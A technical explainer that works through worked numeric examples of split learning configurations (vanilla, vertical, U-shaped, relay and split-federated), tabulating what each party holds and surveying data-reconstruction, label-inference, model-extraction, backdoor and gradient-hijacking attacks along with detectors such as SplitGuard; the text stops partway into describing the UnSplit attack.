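# Vanilla, vertical, U-shaped and split-federated learning: which threat each configuration leaves exposed

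## How one network is trained across several parties

Split learning trains one neural network across several parties, each holding some of its layers. The data owner runs the first layers and sends the intermediate result to another party, which runs the rest. The original records (scans, purchase histories, typed text) stay with their owner.

The method comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, had hospitals and financial firms in mind, which often have too few labelled examples to train a good model alone, lack the computing power for a large one, and may not share their users' data. In their design, the party with the computers chose the network's architecture and kept some of the parameters to itself, so it also had something to protect. In the same year, Vepakomma, Swedish and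 colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, worked out arrangements for medicine, such as a radiology centre and a pathology laboratory training one diagnostic model without showing each other their records. Access to large datasets is still a major obstacle for machine learning, according to Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026) in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, because privacy law, ownership and the difficulty of coordination keep the data apart.

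### Layers, loss and gradients

A neural network is a function made of simpler functions, called layers, that run one after another. A typical layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sums, often replacing every negative sum with zero. The resulting numbers, called activations, are the next layer's input. For example, the first layer might take in an image's pixel values, and the last might output a probability for each possible diagnosis.

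Training a network means finding good weights for it. Each training example has an input x and a correct answer, the label y. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label as a single number L. The gradient of the loss lists its derivative with respect to each weight, which is the rate at which L changes as that weight increases. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. Training repeats this step with the next batch, for thousands of steps in total.

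The network is a chain of functions, so its derivatives follow from the chain rule. If L depends on z, and z depends on a weight w, then dL/dw = (dL/dz) × (dz/dw). Backpropagation, the standard procedure, applies this rule from the last layer to the first. Each layer needs only its own input and weights and the derivative from the layer after it.

A network with two weights is enough to show how training can be split between parties. Let the first layer compute z = wx and the second compute vz, with the loss L = ½(vz − y)². If x = 2, w = 3, v = 0.5 and y = 1, then z is 6, the output is 3 and the loss is 2. In the backward pass, the derivative of L with respect to the output is 3 − 1 = 2, with respect to z it is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and with respect to w it is 1 × 2 = 2. The last multiplication uses only the derivative at z and the input x, so the party that performs it doesn't need to know v or y.

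### One training step between two parties

A boundary called the cut layer divides the network in two. The client, which owns the inputs, runs the layers before the cut, called the head, f. The server runs the layers after it, called the body, g. In the simplest arrangement, usually called vanilla, the server also has the labels; Gupta and Raskar's client sent them along with the activations. A training step then goes as follows.

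1. The client computes z = f(x) for each example in a batch and sends the results, which the field calls smashed data.
2. The server computes g(z), compares it with y and obtains the loss L.
3. The server works backwards through g. This gives it the derivatives of L with respect to its own weights, which it uses to update them, and the derivatives with respect to z.
4. The server sends the derivatives with respect to z, the cut-layer gradient, to the client.
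5. The client carries on backwards through f and updates the head.

Write θ_f for the weights of the head and θ_g for those of the body. The server can compute ∂L/∂θ_g from z, y and θ_g, all of which it has. For the client, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_f} = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_f}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

for one example, and the client adds up the results over the batch. The first factor involves only x and θ_f, so the client works it out at home. The second factor is the message from the server. One message in each direction therefore suffices to train both parts, and neither party needs the other's weights.

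Gupta and Raskar showed that the procedure produces the same network as training on one machine, given the same starting weights and order of data. In their tests, the two methods reached 92.43% and 92.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and both reached 57.1% on the much larger ImageNet. With several clients, each in turn loads the head that the previous client trained and continues from there. When they divided CIFAR-10 evenly among ten clients, training on one client's share gave 72.53% accuracy and training on all ten gave 92.45%, and this gain is the reason to train together. However, matching ordinary training exactly weakens secrecy, because the server receives the same activations that ordinary training would produce at that layer, with no noise or rounding added.

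Those activations can contain more numbers than the input. In *LightSplit*, Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues (2026) cut a ResNet-18, a common image network, at a point where each 32 × 32 picture becomes 4,096 numbers, up from 3,072 in the original (three colour values per pixel). The gradient sent back contains as many numbers as the activations, and over 100 passes through CIFAR-10 with five clients, the traffic totals 152.6 gigabytes.

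The returning message has content of its own. For a yes-or-no label, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, derive the cut-layer gradient as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = (p - y)\,\nabla_z\, g(z),$$

where g(z) is the body's raw score and p the probability that the network assigns to "yes". The label y is sitting inside the message. In arrangements where the client is not supposed to know the labels, that matters a good deal.

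### What federated learning sends instead

Federated learning, the older and better-known method, divides the data among the parties but not the network. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced it for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The server sends the whole current model to a random selection of clients. Each client trains that model on its own examples, often for several passes, and returns the changed weights. The server then averages the returned weights and gives more influence to clients with more examples.

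Each such update combines many examples. A client with 600 examples that makes five passes in batches of ten performs 300 training steps before it sends anything. Combining examples gives some protection, though how much depends on the model. McMahan and colleagues point out that if the features are a list of which words occur, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly the words a user typed. They add that the sum of many gradients in a dense image network is harder to attack, though attacks are still possible.

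In split learning, the parties exchange separate values for each example instead of blending the examples together. For a batch of B examples and a cut layer d numbers wide, the activations and the gradients each form a matrix of B rows and d columns, with one row per example. Li and colleagues stress that the sender cannot average or shuffle the gradient rows first, because the receiver needs each row in its place to compute the head's gradient correctly. They conclude that the usual form of differential privacy does not fit these messages. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the result of a computation hardly depends on whether any one person's data was used. Its usual form hides one participant in an aggregate, but there is no aggregate here, and both parties know which examples are in the batch.

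The same fact rules out secure aggregation, a standard protection in federated learning. A federated server needs only the sum of its clients' updates, so cryptography can give it the sum while hiding the individual updates. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's earlier federated system, which combined secure aggregation with added noise. A split-learning server must put each row through g separately, so a sum of rows would be useless to it. However, an owner who wants to keep the model secret has a reason to prefer split learning, because a federated client receives the complete model and a split-learning client does not.

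The original attraction of split learning was that it required little computation from each client. For CIFAR-10 on VGG, an image network of the time, with 100 clients, Vepakomma and colleagues reported 0.1548 teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations) per client for split learning against 29.4 for federated learning, about 190 times less. In their bandwidth comparison on CIFAR-100, a variant with a hundred classes, split learning needed more data transfer than federated learning with 100 clients (6 gigabytes per client against 3) but less with 500 (1.2 against 2.4). Split-learning traffic depends on the number of examples each client has, which falls fivefold when five times as many clients share the same dataset, whereas federated traffic depends mostly on the size of the model.

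These figures are from 2018, for small image networks, and are now of historical interest. There is since another way to reduce the burden on clients. In the system that Daly and colleagues built for Google's Android keyboard, training runs inside sealed hardware on servers, so phones no longer compute gradients.

### What a party can lose, and to whom

Training this way puts four things at risk: the inputs, the labels, each party's part of the model, and the integrity of the trained network. In data reconstruction, an attacker recovers the input x from the messages. In label inference, an attacker recovers the labels, which can be just as sensitive, since a label may be a diagnosis or a purchase. In model extraction, a party builds a working copy of layers it was never given. Integrity means that the trained network does what its owners intended. An attacker can damage it by lowering accuracy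 or by planting a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network give a chosen output whenever a certain trigger appears in the input.

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classifies both theft of training data and theft of model parameters as privacy attacks. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's behaviour, is more careful, noting that model extraction strictly concerns the confidentiality of the model, not the privacy of any individual. Someone choosing a configuration should keep the two apart, because a stolen model harms the firm that paid for it, while a reconstructed scan harms a patient. The two are still linked, since an attacker with a copy of the model can use it to go after the data.

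How much an attacker can take also depends on how far it is willing to deviate from the protocol. Aumann and Lindell (2009), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, give the standard definitions of the two types that cryptographers distinguish. A semi-honest party follows the protocol as specified, while a malicious party may deviate from it arbitrarily. Work on split learning more often calls the semi-honest party honest-but-curious. Such a party may still analyse everything it receives for any length of time, and may use auxiliary data, meaning examples of its own that resemble the private ones. According to Cihangiroglu and colleagues, an honest-but-curious server can draw on the activations, the gradients it exchanges with the clients, and its own weights at every stage of training.

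A malicious server can do more, because the client applies whatever gradient arrives. The client does not have g, so it cannot check the gradient by recomputing it. The server can send false gradients that steer the head towards a function that suits the server. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a review of attacks on split learning, note that active interference gives the attacker more control, but passive observation is harder to detect. A safety result obtained against an honest-but-curious server therefore does not automatically hold against a malicious one.

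### Why "raw data never leave" is not a privacy guarantee

In split learning, the data owner keeps the raw input x and sends the server f(x), the output of the head. The method is usually promoted on the grounds that raw data never leave their owner, but whether the server can recover x from f(x) depends on f. If the head only reversed the order of the pixels, the raw images would still never leave their owner, yet the server could recover every image by reversing the pixels again.

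By the data-processing inequality, nothing computed from x alone can contain more information about x than x itself. McMahan and colleagues cite this in favour of federated updates, and it also holds for smashed data. The bound is unhelpful, though, because it allows smashed data to contain all the information in the input. This happens whenever the head maps different inputs to different outputs.

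In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard training conditions, two different texts almost surely produce different activations in a language model. They also give an algorithm that rebuilds the text one word-piece at a time, trying candidates until one reproduces the observed activations. They tested it on 100 prompts of 20 word-pieces each, using activations from GPT-2 Small, an older model. It recovered every prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the activations at every position in the text and the weights of the layers that produced them. A server that receives the output of an unmodified public model's first layers has both.

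When the client keeps the head's weights secret, the server is worse off, and Gupta and Raskar rested their security argument on this. A fully connected layer with N outputs has at least N! equivalent versions, one for each ordering of the outputs. With 4,096 outputs and one second per trial, a server that tried them all would need longer than the age of the universe. They presented this as a sketch and left rigorous analysis aside. The arithmetic is right, but it only bounds an attacker who tries orderings one at a time, and nobody has to work that way. (A shuffled list of N numbers also has N! orderings, and a computer sorts it in an instant.)

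In the two-weight network from earlier, keeping the weight w secret may do little to protect the inputs. A server that sees z = 6 cannot tell whether x was 2 with w = 3, or 1 with w = 6. But the client uses the same w for the whole batch, so if the next two values are 12 and 3, the server knows that the three inputs are in the ratio 2 : 4 : 1. If it also knows roughly how large such inputs usually are, it can estimate their values. Real heads are far more complicated than one multiplication, but attacks on them also use many examples passed through the same function and some auxiliary data.

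Researchers therefore need to measure how much leaks in practice. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a broad survey, listed formal privacy guarantees for split learning as an open problem. Cihangiroglu and colleagues (2026) shrink the smashed data before sending it, but they still claim no formal guarantee and instead test their method against attacks. *Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction* (2026) calls for at least one concrete leakage test in any clinical evaluation and treats the position of the cut as a security setting.

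Collaborative training can offer a formal privacy guarantee, but keeping data local does not provide it. In the new keyboard system of Daly and colleagues, the training data leave the phone in encrypted form. Sealed hardware releases the decryption keys only to programs that outsiders can inspect, and differential privacy limits what the finished model can reveal about any one user. The guarantee also depends on the security of that hardware, and the current generation has known weaknesses.

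## Who holds and receives what in each configuration

Anyone assessing a split-learning system should start by writing down, for each party, what it owns, what it receives from the others, and what it could compute from the two together. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, fit this into one line. Their honest-but-curious server makes a guess X̂ at a batch of private inputs by computing

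$$\hat{X} = \mathcal{A}(Y, Z, \theta_g, D'),$$

where 𝒜 is the attack, Y the labels, Z the smashed data, θ_g the body's weights and D′ some auxiliary data. The head's weights are missing from the brackets because the client keeps them. The server cannot run the head on inputs of its own choosing either. If the client also kept the labels, Y would drop out and a gradient computed by the client would take its place. Most of the difference between configurations comes down to what stands in those brackets, and for which party.

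### A network small enough to follow by hand

The same three-stage network can run in every configuration. Suppose a patient has a scan score x₁ = 2, a blood value x₂ = 1, and a severity grade y = 1, which is the label.

- The first stage multiplies each input by its own weight: z₁ = 3x₁ = 6 and z₂ = 2x₂ = 2.
- The second stage combines the results: a = 0.5z₁ − z₂ = 1.
- The third stage doubles a. The output is 2 and the loss is ½(2 − 1)² = 0.5.

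In the backward pass, the derivative of the loss is 2 − 1 = 1 with respect to the output, 2 × 1 = 2 with respect to a, and (2 × 0.5, 2 × −1) = (1, −2) with respect to (z₁, z₂). Multiplying the last pair by the inputs gives the derivatives for the two first-stage weights, (2, −2). With a step size of 0.1, those weights change from (3, 2) to (2.8, 2.2).

### Two arrangements that share the name "vanilla"

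In the basic algorithm of Gupta and Raskar, one client has the inputs and the label. The client sends the server the smashed data (6, 2) and the label 1. The server runs the second and third stages and returns the cut-layer gradient (1, −2). It never receives the inputs (2, 1) or the head's weights (3, 2), but it has the label itself.

A language model learns to predict the next word-piece, so its labels are the input text shifted by one position. Uploading the labels therefore amounts to leaking the raw text, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*. A firm that fine-tuned a model on private letters this way would be sending the letters along with the activations meant to replace them.

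Other papers use "vanilla" for an arrangement in which the server has the labels from the start. For example, a clinic might have the scans and an insurer the record of who later fell ill. The clinic sends (6, 2), the insurer returns (1, −2), and the labels stay with the insurer. *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* (Liu and Lyu, 2022) shows both arrangements but uses "vanilla" only for this one. In this arrangement, the parties must first find out which records they have in common. They use private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the entries on both parties' lists.

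The numbers are the same in both arrangements, but the secrets differ. A client that uploads its labels already knows them and has nothing to infer from the gradient. Where the server owns the labels, the client is the party that must not learn them, and yet the gradient depends on y. (Had y been 3, the server would have returned (−1, 2).)

Papers disagree on what "vanilla" split learning means. Liu, Wang and colleagues define it as the configuration in which the client uploads its labels to the server. Khan and Michalas, when they discuss backdoors, describe it as the case where the client has the features and the server has the labels. Zhu and colleagues write that the server holds the labels, which fits either definition. Readers therefore have to check who originally owned the labels in any result about "vanilla split learning". If the server did, the system is two-party vertical split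 learning, and it is clearer to call it that and keep "vanilla" for systems where the client uploads the labels.

### Vertical: different features of the same people

A radiology centre now holds x₁, a pathology laboratory holds x₂ and a hospital holds y. The centre and the laboratory are feature holders, each with its own head of one weight. The hospital is the label holder and runs the second and third stages.

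1. The centre sends 6 and the laboratory sends 2.
2. The hospital joins these into (6, 2), finishes the forward pass and computes the loss from its own label.
3. The hospital returns 1 to the centre and −2 to the laboratory, and each updates its weight.

Neither feature holder sees the other's messages. In *PyVertical*, Romanini, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2021) built open-source software for this arrangement and tried it on images of handwritten digits cut down the middle. One party held the left halves, another held the right halves, and a "data scientist" held the labels.

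Two steps of their protocol outside training also affect what each party knows. The data scientist, as the label holder, designs the heads and sends them out, so it knows their architecture and can know their starting weights. It also matches records separately with each feature holder, works out which people appear in every dataset, and sends back the list. The feature holders never learn of each other's existence, but each learns that the people on the list also appear in someone else's records, which is already sensitive information if those records belong to a cancer clinic.

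### U-shaped: the labels stay with the client

Gupta and Raskar also proposed a way to avoid the label upload. They wrapped the network around so that its last layers return to the client. In the small network, the client now runs the first stage (the head) and the third (the tail), and the server runs only the second (the body). One training step takes four messages:

1. The client sends the smashed data, (6, 2).
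2. The server sends back the body's output, 1.
3. The client finishes the forward pass, computes the loss, updates the tail and sends the gradient at the second cut, 2.
4. The server updates the body and sends the gradient at the first cut, (1, −2).

The client computes the 2 in the third message from y and sends it to the server, which never receives y itself. Label inference in this configuration starts from that 2.

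Hiding the labels costs traffic. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, the U-shape strictly doubles the communication of a training step. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Edge-assisted U-Shaped Split Federated Learning with Privacy-preserving for Internet of Things*, give a formula from which one can see when that holds. Let D₁ and D₂ be the sizes of one example's activations at the first and second cut. For a batch of B examples, a step moves

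$$2BD_1 \ \text{ with one cut and } \ 2B(D_1 + D_2) \ \text{ with two.}$$

A second cut doubles the traffic only if it is as wide as the first. In a language model the two are usually equally wide, because each layer passes on as many numbers per word-piece as it receives. In the small network, the second cut is half as wide as the first, so the traffic rises from four numbers to six. ResNet-18 narrows to 512 numbers just before its last layer, so a second cut there would add only an eighth to the traffic of the 4,096-wide cut in Cihangiroglu and colleagues' experiment. However, it would leave a tail of one layer, and Liu, Wang and colleagues note that one known label attack works mainly against tails that shallow. A second cut doubles the number of messages whatever its width, and each message adds delay on a slow connection.

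Compression can reduce the amount of data exchanged. *SplitCom* (2026), a system for fine-tuning language models, reuses stored activations and gradients when the new ones are similar enough. In the U-shaped configuration, it needs a separate similarity threshold for each of the four messages.

### Relay training: clients take turns

Often many clients have the same kind of complete examples, such as hospitals that each have scans and diagnoses for their own patients. They all train the same head, so it has to get from one client to the next.

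In relay training, the original method, one client works with the server at a time. After the first client trains on the patient above, its head is (2.8, 2.2). A second client has a patient with inputs (2, 2) and label 0. It asks the server who trained last, fetches the head from that client, and sends the server (5.6, 4.4) and the label. The rest of the step is as before. Gupta and Raskar let clients pass the head directly or through a store, which may be the server itself, and in both cases the sender encrypts the weights. In a U-shaped relay, as in *ZORRO* (2025), each client also passes on its tail.

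The order in which clients train affects the model's performance. In *Vulnerability Due to Training Order in Split Learning*, Madaan, Gawali and colleagues (2021) trained a U-shaped tuberculosis detector on five collections of chest X-rays. For one hospital, the F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with missed cases and false alarms) was 0.30 when it trained first in every round and 0.76 when it trained last. When it trained first, later clients overwrote what the server's layers had learned from its data. Each client kept its own head, so no client saw another's weights, but training in turn still reduced accuracy.

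### Split-federated learning: clients work at once

In relay training, only one client trains at a time. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) lets clients train in parallel. The main server runs the body, and a second server, the fed server, keeps the clients' heads in sync by averaging them, as a federated server averages whole models.

Let both clients start with the head (3, 2).

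1. The first client sends the main server (6, 2) and its label 1. The second sends (6, 4) and its label 0.
2. The main server returns (1, −2) to the first client and (−2, 4) to the second.
3. The clients update their heads to (2.8, 2.2) and (3.4, 1.2) and send these to the fed server.
4. The fed server returns the average, (3.1, 1.7), to both.

In version 1 of split-federated learning, the main server processes each client's smashed data separately with the same body, so every client's gradient comes from that body, and combines the resulting updates at the end of the round. In version 2, the main server takes the clients in random order and updates the body after each, so every client after the first gets a gradient from a body that has already changed. Each party receives the same kinds of messages in both versions. Version 3, which Madaan and colleagues used, averages the server's part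 and leaves each client its own head, so it doesn't need a fed server.

By Thapa and colleagues' analysis, a client sends and receives as much data as in relay training. The parallel form saves time.

### The exposure table

In the table, "own" means a party has the item from the start or produces it, and "gets" means another party sends it. The relay and split-federated rows apply when clients upload their labels.

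| Configuration | Party | Inputs | Labels | Smashed data | Gradients | Head weights | Body weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Client | own | own | own | gets | own | – |
| | Server | – | gets | gets | own | – | own |
| Two-party vertical (also called "vanilla") | Feature holder | own | – | own | gets | own | – |
| | Label holder | – | own | gets | own | – | own |
| Vertical, several feature holders | Each feature holder | own features | – | own | gets its share | own | – |
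| | Label holder | – (or some features) | own | gets all | own | – (may know the start) | own |
| U-shaped | Client | own | own | own, and gets the body's output | own at second cut, gets at first | own, and the tail | – |
| | Server | – | – | gets | gets at second cut, own at first | – | own |
| Relay | Each client | own | own | own | gets | gets from the last client | – |
| | Server | – | gets | gets all | own | – (or an encrypted copy) | own |
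| Split-federated | Each client | own | own | own | gets | gets the average | – |
| | Main server | – | gets | gets all | own | – | own |
| | Fed server | – | – | – | – | gets all | – |

A party that receives **smashed data without inputs** can attempt data reconstruction. Every server and label holder in the table except the fed server is in this position, and moving the labels does not change that. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) describes a false-gradient attack that needs no labels. The passive attack of Zhu and colleagues uses the labels in the vanilla form, whether the client uploaded them or the server already had them. In their U-shaped version, the server trains a substitute for the missing tail and tries to recover the labels along with the inputs. In vertical learning with several parties, the label holder receives the others' smashed data, and a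 feature holder receives information about its peers only indirectly, through its own gradient.

A party that receives **gradients without labels** can infer the labels from the gradients. The feature holder in vertical learning and the server in the U-shape are both in this position. The attack that Li, Sun and colleagues derived from the (p − y) factor assumes the attacker is a feature holder. Liu and Lyu designed theirs for both positions, so the attacker is the client in vertical learning and the server in the U-shape. Khan and Michalas introduce label inference as a problem of the U-shape and then discuss model completion, in which the attacker adds layers to its part of the model and trains them on a few labelled examples. But in their comparison of attacks, they mark model completion as applying to vanilla and not to the U-shape.

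Model extraction is easier for a party that sees both the input and the output of someone else's layers. A vanilla server sees the output of the client's head but not its input, whereas a U-shaped client sees both the input and the output of the server's body. In the small example, the client sent the gradient 2 and got back (1, −2). Dividing the returned values by 2 gives 0.5 and −1, which are the server's weights. Real bodies are not linear, and copying one would take many examples and a good deal of training. Even so, the U-shape shows the client more of the server's body than the vanilla form does, which matters to a firm that wants to protect that body.

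**With head weights alone**, the fed server is in roughly the same position as a federated server, but it receives a smaller part of the model. It gets each client's head before averaging, so it can work out the first client's head gradient, (2, −2), from the step size and the change in weights from (3, 2) to (2.8, 2.2).

The table shows less about integrity, because integrity depends on what a party sends. A client with its own labels can plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some examples and relabelling them, whether it uploads the labels or uses them in its own tail. Khan and Michalas note that this is harder where the server owns the labels, because the client must first infer which examples belong to its target class. VILLAIN, one of the backdoor attacks they review, assumes that the server owns the labels. The label-flipping attacks that Liu, Wang and colleagues collect for relay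 and split-federated training assume that clients control their own labels.

### When two parties collude

If two parties pool what they have, their rows in the table merge. In split-federated learning, the main server has the smashed data (6, 2) and the fed server has the head (3, 2) with which the round began. Dividing gives the inputs, (2, 1). A real head takes more work to invert, but an attacker with its weights can search for an input that reproduces the smashed data. Thapa and colleagues therefore assume that no servers or clients collude. Pasquini and colleagues likewise remark that a single server in both roles would violate the protocol's security. (Thapa and colleagues allow one exception: the main server may do the averaging if the clients encrypt their heads in a form it can average without reading.)

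Any client can take the fed server's place here, since every client has the shared head. The same is true of relay training, where encrypting the head in transit does not protect it from a client that has the key. A server that can enrol its own client does not need an accomplice.

If the clients in a U-shaped system share a tail, one dishonest client can also expose the labels by revealing the tail to the server. For example, if the body outputs 1 and the client returns a gradient of 2, a server that knows the tail multiplies by 2 can solve 2 = 2 × (2 × 1 − y) to get y = 1.

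Collusion achieves less in vertical learning, because the feature holders do not share a head. If the hospital and the radiology centre collude, they know x₁, y and the whole network except the laboratory's weight. The laboratory's message, 2, is the product of that weight and an input, and they know neither unless the hospital supplied the weight. If the two feature holders collude against the hospital, they have all the features and both gradients, which should make the label easier to infer, but they do not get the body.

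### Other designs and combinations

Vepakomma and colleagues sketched three further designs. In extended vanilla, another client processes the joined outputs of several parties before they go to the server. In the multi-task design, the joined outputs go to several servers, each of which trains a model for its own purpose. The multi-hop design sends activations down a chain of clients, each with a few layers, and the last client passes them to the server. Gupta and Raskar envisaged a similar chain, modelled on Tor, a network that relays web traffic so that no single relay can identify both its sender and its destination. They hoped to hide the data owner's identity as well as the data. Each of these designs adds at least one party that receives somebody else's activations. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Split and Aggregation Learning for Foundation Models Over Mobile Embodied AI Network*,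 still sort the field into much the same types: simple vanilla, extended vanilla, split learning without label sharing, and vertical.

Real systems combine these forms. *USPLIT-VQA* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about images, pairs a U-shaped split with weighted averaging across clients. Cihangiroglu and colleagues describe U-shaped learning in which clients exchange both heads and tails. Each combination needs its own inventory, because small choices about who does the averaging can change which party holds what. In the algorithm of *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* (2025), for example, the party that averages the heads also initialises the whole network and sends the server its part, so it knows the starting weights of a body it would not otherwise see.

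*Guarding the Middle* (Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan, 2026) uses a U-shaped split-federated system in which a training server runs a separate body for each client. After every round, a parameter server receives the heads, bodies and tails, and so has the complete model. The threat model treats only the training server as curious. To protect the smashed data, the system averages it over groups of clients before it enters the body. As the paper describes it, the parameter server does this averaging, so it would have both the clients' heads and their smashed data. SplitFed uses two servers to keep these apart.

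In Tang and colleagues' system, the clients upload their heads and tails to the edge server that runs the body, and this server merges the three parts. The server therefore has both the head's weights and the smashed data, and can try to recover the inputs without colluding with anyone. This contradicts Tang and colleagues' statement that each part of the model remains inaccessible to the others.

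## Vanilla split learning: how the server recovers the client's inputs

In vanilla split learning, the server is the main threat to the client's inputs. It can store the smashed data and labels from every pass through the dataset and go on analysing them after training ends. It also runs the body, whose weights contain information about what the hidden head computes, because training fits the body to the head. A dishonest server can also steer the head's training through the gradients it returns. Pasquini and colleagues note that because each client's smashed data arrive separately, the server can always tell which client's example it has reconstructed.

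The server doesn't have the head and can't even query it with its own inputs. Zhu and colleagues note that recovering the client's inputs is also harder because a deep head passes on less detail about the input than a shallow one, and because the head changes at every training step, so the same photograph produces different smashed data each time it is used.

Researchers have found several ways for the server to recover the client's inputs without having the head. Each attack below drops a requirement of an earlier attack, though most add a new one.

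### Steering the head with false gradients

In feature-space hijacking, the attack that Pasquini and colleagues introduced, the server makes the client train a head that the server already knows how to invert. It drops the classification task and trains three networks of its own:

- a pilot network f̃, which turns images into outputs of the same size as the smashed data;
- a decoder f̃⁻¹, which turns those outputs back into images;
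- a discriminator D, which estimates how likely an output is to come from the pilot and not from the client's head.

The server trains the pilot and the decoder together on public images X_pub that resemble the private ones, until the decoder reproduces what went into the pilot. It then has to bring the client's head into line with the pilot. For each batch of private images X_priv, it updates D to minimise

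$$\mathcal{L}_D = \log\big(1 - D(\tilde f(X_{pub}))\big) + \log D(f(X_{priv})),$$

which pushes D towards 1 on the pilot's outputs and towards 0 on the client's. It then sends the client the gradient of

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \log\big(1 - D(f(X_{priv}))\big).$$

The client mistakes this for the ordinary gradient and applies it, which lowers the loss by making the head's outputs more like the pilot's. Once the two sets of outputs overlap, the server runs its decoder on the smashed data and obtains approximate copies of the private images.

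A head with one weight shows the mechanism. Suppose all inputs, private and public, lie between 1 and 3, the client's head computes 3x, and the pilot computes 2x. The client's outputs then run from 3 to 9 and the pilot's from 2 to 6. D gives values above 6 a low score, so the false gradient pushes the client's weight down until it reaches 2, after which the server gets x by halving z. Because the server matches only the overall spread of the two networks' outputs and never compares them on the same input, some ambiguity can remain. If the inputs were spread symmetrically around zero, a weight of −2 would fit just as well, and the decoder would get every sign wrong. In practice the match is usually good enough, but *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues) reports clear colour shifts in some of the hijacked reconstructions, which may be an error of this kind.

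The attacker doesn't need to know the head's architecture or the task. Pasquini and colleagues accurately recovered handwritten digits and pictures of clothing within about 1,000 training steps, and faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in about 3,000. Across the four cut depths they tried, a deeper cut slowed the attack but hardly changed the final error. The public images didn't have to match the client's closely. With CelebA as the public set, the attack recovered infants and black-and-white pictures from another face collection, although CelebA contains neither. When they removed one digit from the public set, the server could still reconstruct it, and the error was noticeably larger only when the missing digit was zero.

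An attacker who wants only one fact about each person can replace the decoder with a classifier. This version of the attack inferred the gender of the people in the photographs with over 90% accuracy and took fewer steps than full reconstruction.

During this attack, the joint model never learns its task. Clients may not notice at first, because they depend on the server to tell them how well the model is doing. A dishonest server can make up the validation error and keep training going for as long as it needs.

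### How clients can detect hijacking

A client can't confirm that the server is training honestly by asking for a demonstration of the model, because the server could train a legitimate model on the side with the same smashed data and show that one. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) therefore builds a test into training. The client occasionally sends a batch with random labels. An honest server's gradients for that batch should be larger than usual and point in a different direction, because the labels contradict what the model has learned. A hijacking server's gradients should look the same as usual, because the hijacking loss doesn't use labels.

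Let F be the gradients from fake batches, R those from regular batches, and R₁ and R₂ two random halves of R. Write θ for the angle between the summed gradients of two sets and d for the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

$$S = \frac{\theta(F,R)\,d(F,R) - \theta(R_1,R_2)\,d(R_1,R_2)}{d(F,R) + d(R_1,R_2) + \varepsilon},$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Under hijacking, F, R₁ and R₂ are in effect three random samples of the same gradients, so S stays low. Under honest training it rises. In experiments on four standard image datasets, the difference appeared before the server could extract anything useful. The client discards its own updates from the fake batches, but an honest server doesn't know which batches are fake and trains the body on them, which costs some accuracy.

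A server that expects the test can evade it, as Fu, Ma and colleagues show with their SplitSpy attack in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*. The server trains an honest model on the side and uses it to find the fake examples, which are the ones whose labels the honest model predicts worst. It treats the worst 10% as fake (up to 40% early on, while the honest model is still poor) and returns honest gradients for those and hijacking gradients for the rest. Its SplitGuard scores fell within the range of honest training on all three datasets tested. The stolen images were as good as those from hijacking without any detector. Their structural similarity to the originals (SSIM, which is 1 for identical images) was about 0.66, against 0.086 when SplitGuard detected the original attack.

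Fu and colleagues then designed the Gradients Scrutinizer, a detector that needs no fake batches and instead compares the gradients of pairs of examples. In honest training, two examples with the same label tend to get more similar gradients than two with different labels, and under hijacking this gap should vanish. The detector combines the size of the gap with how smoothly the similarities change over time and how much the same-label and different-label similarities overlap. Fu and colleagues report that it catches both the original attack and SplitSpy, as well as four further attacks they designed to evade it.

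Their proof that the gap vanishes is weaker than their experiments. It assumes that if no label enters the loss, the expected gradient is the same for every class. But the gradient also depends on the smashed data, which differ between a cat and a truck. The detector therefore relies on the measured difference, which was large enough for detection. They tuned its seven constants and threshold on one set of clothing pictures, then kept those values for the other datasets. *SplitOut* (2023) instead treats hijacked gradients as outliers, with the aim of avoiding such tuning.

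Hijacking is thus a serious danger mainly to clients that run no detector. Cihangiroglu and colleagues conclude that passive reconstruction is the main practical threat. A detector can only examine what the server sends. If the server computes every gradient as the protocol prescribes and runs its attack separately, its messages are identical to an honest server's, so the detector cannot identify the attack.

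Checking what an attacker sends is safer than trusting the label "semi-honest". *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) applies the term to a server that injects artificial samples into training, which departs from the protocol in a way that a client might notice.

### Searching for the input and the head together

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022), in *UnSplit*, asked how far a passive server could get with no auxiliary data at all. Their server knows only the architecture of the head, which is realistic if the server's operator designed the network. It makes up random head weights θ̃ and a trial image x̃, and then improves them in turn:

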